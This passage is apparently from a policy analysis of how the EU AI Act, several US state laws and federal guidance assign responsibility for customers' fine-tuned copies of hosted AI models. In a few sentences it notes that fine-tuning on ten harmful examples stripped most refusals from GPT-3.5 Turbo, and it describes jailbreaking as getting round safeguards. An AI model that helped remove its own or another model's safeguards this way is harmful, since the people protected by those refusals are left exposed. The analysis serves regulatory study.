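To reach the threshold, a customer would have to train on roughly nine times as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. On a chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, this would take about 2.3 million hours and cost about $4.6 million at $2 an hour. Almost no customer of a hosted service will do that. A company with thousands of its own chips could, most likely starting from an open-weight model. With 4,000 such chips, it would take about 24 days.

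Customers who fine-tune a hosted model usually don't know how much computing went into the original. If they can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead: a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. A job of $10^{21}$ operations is only about 33 times below the lower threshold, so a customer who fine-tunes a small model heavily is closer to it than the table suggests.

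A customer that crossed the threshold by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model would have to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the model was classed as having systemic risk, the customer would take on the full set of safety duties and have to notify the Commission. The Commission expects few companies to cross the threshold now, but more to do so as they put more resources into modifying models. Its guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

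A footnote in the guidelines may matter more to hosted tuning than the one-third threshold. In it, the Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, for example when a customer tunes through an online service. A hosted customer never has the weights. If the provider that hosts the model and runs the training counts as having modified it, the tuned copy is part of the lifecycle the provider must keep assessing. The hospital would then have no duties as a provider of the model, and OpenAI or Google would have to cover the hospital's copy in its own risk assessment.

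That result seems sensible, but the Commission says only that it will decide case by case. The result is harder to apply when the host isn't the developer. Microsoft, for example, holds the weights of the OpenAI models it serves and runs its customers' tuning jobs. OpenAI knows most about the models' dangers but sees none of the customers' files.

Customers can also take on legal duties because of what they build. Under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider. A school that tuned a model to grade its pupils would be more likely to fall under these rules than a hospital that tuned one to assign billing codes, because the Act's high-risk uses include assessing students.

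### Why computing power is a poor measure of danger

Of the fine-tuning jobs in the table, the one using ten harmful examples is the most likely to matter for safety, and it is the furthest below the threshold. In 2023, a job of about that size was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The amount of training indicates little about what a model learned, because training on patient notes can take exactly as many operations as training on malware.

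A relative threshold also gives customers the most room on the largest models. If a developer trained its model with $10^{26}$ operations, a customer that knew this could use $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ before becoming responsible, ten times as much as on the model in the table. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computing for a bigger model, and it didn't want to treat companies that modify small models unfairly. That is a good reason if the goal is to identify who has done enough work to count as a provider, but a poor one for finding dangerous copies, which are more likely to come from the strongest models.

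The Commission's general principle would work better than its numerical test. A fine-tuning job that removes most of a model's refusals arguably changes its systemic risk significantly, however small the job is. But the FAQ tells companies that they become providers "specifically when" their modification exceeds the one-third threshold, so few will consider the general principle.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg (2025) to sort modifications by kind. They count retrieval, system prompts and fine-tuning with minor adjustments as insubstantial, though nobody has defined "minor". Substantial changes include heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards). Under this proposal, a customer who trained away refusals with ten examples might be responsible for the result.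 However, a hospital that used reinforcement fine-tuning with a second model as the grader might be responsible too, even though its patient notes are harmless.

A threshold based on computing power is practical because a customer can work out the figure before starting and an official can check it afterwards. California's legislature set similar requirements when it ordered a yearly review of its own definitions: developers should know early whether a law covers them, and outsiders should be able to verify it. A test based on whether a model loses its refusals would meet neither requirement, because a school can't tell before fine-tuning its tutor whether that will happen. Making the school a provider wouldn't help much either, since the host has the filters, the logs and the staff who could fix the model. It is therefore reasonable to leave customers below the threshold alone, as long as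 the rules make someone else responsible for their copies. EU law probably does this through the provider's continuing duties, but American state law mostly doesn't.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". If a company trains a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and then spends $2 \times 10^{25}$ on reinforcement learning, the model is covered, though neither stage alone would be enough. The clause concerns the developer's own tuning,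 and a customer becomes a "frontier developer" under SB 53 only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

SB 53 comes closest to addressing hosted tuning in its definition of "deploy", which is to make a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Selling tuning is therefore a form of deployment. Before deploying a new model, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. If customers can tune the model from the first day, the assessment should take that into account, though the law doesn't specify how.

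Companies usually open a model to tuning after releasing it, as Google did with Gemini 3.8 Flash. California's SB 53 requires a further report only for a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, and opening the same model to tuning doesn't modify it. A customer's tuned copy might count as substantially modified, but the law lets developers set the criteria in their own frameworks. A state Assembly committee, analysing an earlier version of the bill, noted that it set no particular standards for developers' plans. A framework that never mentions tuning by customers, like Google DeepMind's, therefore seems to satisfy the law.

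Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to them. A company that dropped a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, as OpenAI did in April 2025, would now have to publish its reasons.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't disregard a danger because an open-weight model already gives the same help. In effect, California has chosen a pre-AI baseline, which prevents total risk from rising gradually without being noticed.

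These rules may apply to few of the models that customers can tune. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The lighter models that Google has opened to tuning are probably below or near that threshold. California's legislators recognised this gap and wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

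New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, would have closed part of this gap. It covered frontier models and any model distilled from one. Companies often make light models by distillation, so the law might well have covered one that customers can fine-tune. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the legislature then removed the distillation clause, along with a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million. Hochul signed the changes on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text contains California's clause on fine-tuning and its definition of "deploy" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

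Illinois copied the same two passages into SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer has complied, which the other two states do not. A developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An auditor could therefore check whether a developer that promised to test tuned copies had done so, but would have little basis to object if the developer had made no such promise.

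Illinois also nearly settled who is responsible for a customer's tuned copy. Under a draft, the original developer would not count as the "frontier developer" of a version that an unaffiliated person had modified. The person who modified it would count as one only if they met the definition for that version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 21, 2026, deleted this passage without explanation, and the enacted law does not include it.

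The deletion matters because the draft would have left most tuned copies with no responsible developer. It would have excused the original company, and a customer running a small job would not have met the definition of a developer. The enacted law does not settle who is responsible. However, it has no exemption for the original developer, whose duty to assess catastrophic risk covers a model it has made available for modification, so a regulator could reasonably argue that the assessment must include foreseeable tuning.

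### The bill that covered derivatives

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that both houses passed in 2024, did assign this responsibility. It required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care, before release, that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Derivatives included any copy that someone had tuned with less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The developer's safety plan also had to address changes people might make after training. If someone tuned a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and spent more than $10 million on them, the result became a new covered model, for which that person was responsible.

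The bill set its fine-tuning threshold at 30% of the $10^{26}$ operations that brought a model under the bill, close to the EU's one-third. But below that threshold, it explicitly made the original developer responsible. A developer that knew fine-tuning on ten examples could remove its model's refusals would have had to account for that. The bill also barred releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it came closer than any of the later laws to forbidding the fine-tuning of a dangerous model.

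Developers of open-weight models objected that they couldn't control what people did with models they had downloaded. This objection is much weaker for hosted tuning, but the bill's basic duty didn't distinguish between the two cases. Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, arguing that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which also covers only large models but requires much less of their developers. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

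| Rule | Status | How it counts tuning | Who is responsible for a customer's tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | Probably part of the $10^{25}$ total if done before release | The customer above one third of the original computing; below that, probably the provider if it controls the weights |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer's tuning is part of the $10^{26}$ total | No express rule |
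| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Same as California | No express rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Same as California | No express rule, after the deletion |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A large enough job creates a new covered model | The original developer, below $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations |

### Federal guidance

The federal government has issued guidance and orders but has passed no comparable law. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. A company could have stopped its main training run just below the threshold, continued training under the name of fine-tuning, and argued that it didn't have to report. The states' shared clause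 closes that loophole. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

NIST, the federal standards agency, published a draft guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. The guide advises developers to estimate how people could misuse a model before releasing it, taking into account how they will offer it. It describes fine-tuning as one way a misuser could get past safeguards. This is sound advice for a company about to sell fine-tuning, but the draft is voluntary.

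The executive order of June 2026 on testing before release is voluntary too. Crowell & Moring reports that it sets no computing threshold for the models it covers and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency. If the director sets a computing threshold for training alone, the old ambiguity will return. If the director uses tested ability instead, he or she will have to decide whether testers get the model as released or a fine-tuned copy, and that decision may matter more than the threshold.

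### Who pays for the harm

The safety laws concern reports, tests and fines, and don't give people harmed by a tuned model a right to compensation. Illinois's law gives individuals no right to sue over violations, but it leaves existing remedies in place. An injured person would therefore normally have to sue for negligence and show that a company's carelessness caused the harm.

Suppose a school's fine-tuned AI tutor stops refusing harmful requests and tells a pupil how to do something dangerous. The school chose the training data, the host ran the training and approved the tuned model, and the developer sold a service known to weaken refusals. A contract that makes the customer solely responsible, like Google's, may allocate liability between the school and the host, but it doesn't bind the pupil, who can sue both. The pupil would need evidence of what happened in training, but the companies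 hold most of it and some may no longer exist.

Under strict liability, the company hosting the fine-tuning pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. The case for this rule is that victims can't see inside a training job, and that a company liable for damage will test tuned copies without being ordered to. The case against is that the host doesn't choose the customer's data and can't foresee what thousands of customers will do, so it might offer the service only to large companies that can cover its losses.

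In the earlier worked example, misusers did an expected $20 million of damage with the tuned closed model. When the best open model was nearly as dangerous, only $4 million of that was added harm and fine-tuning was worth offering, but a developer that had to pay the whole $20 million would withdraw it. When the open model was much weaker, offering fine-tuning did more harm than good, but a developer that paid nothing would have no financial reason to stop. Making developers pay only for the added harm would give them the right incentive in both cases, but a court can't easily work out what an attacker would have done with another model. A supporter of strict liability could answer that the victims lost $20 million either way, and that counting only added harm lets total risk rise gradually.

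The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also meet the publishing condition by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements. For harms involving a fine-tuned model, liability would depend on whether the developer had been reckless. Since researchers showed in 2023 how cheaply fine-tuning removes refusals, a victim could argue that it was reckless to sell fine-tuning for a highly capable model without testing a tuned copy. But recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness.

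The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. But modifications the manufacturer authorises count as within its control, and a company that sells fine-tuning has authorised them, so the developer would probably stay liable for the school's tutor, perhaps along with whoever built it. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that hosts a model may face liability that some publishers of downloadable weights escape.

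### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have taken action against a company over hosted fine-tuning. That is weak evidence of how regulators will treat it, because the Commission has had the power to impose fines only since August and two of the three state laws haven't taken effect. The American government's strongest intervention in access to models, the restricted releases of June 2026, concerned who could use a model rather than who could fine-tune it.

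*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists ways a law could regulate fine-tuning directly by placing duties on the original developer. The law could require the developer to monitor what customers do to its model and cut off those who misuse it, to block tuning above a set amount of computing, or to refuse customers who have broken the rules before. Monitoring and refusing customers would suit hosted services, which already do some of both. The cap on computing would do little against misuse, because training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes so little computing.

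Another of its options is for the developer to state how much a customer could change a model before exceeding the developer's safety margin, or "buffer". The developer would first have to measure how much tuning adds to the model's dangerous abilities. In Europe, the Code of Practice already gives signatories a reason to do so, while developers in the United States can still decide whether to.
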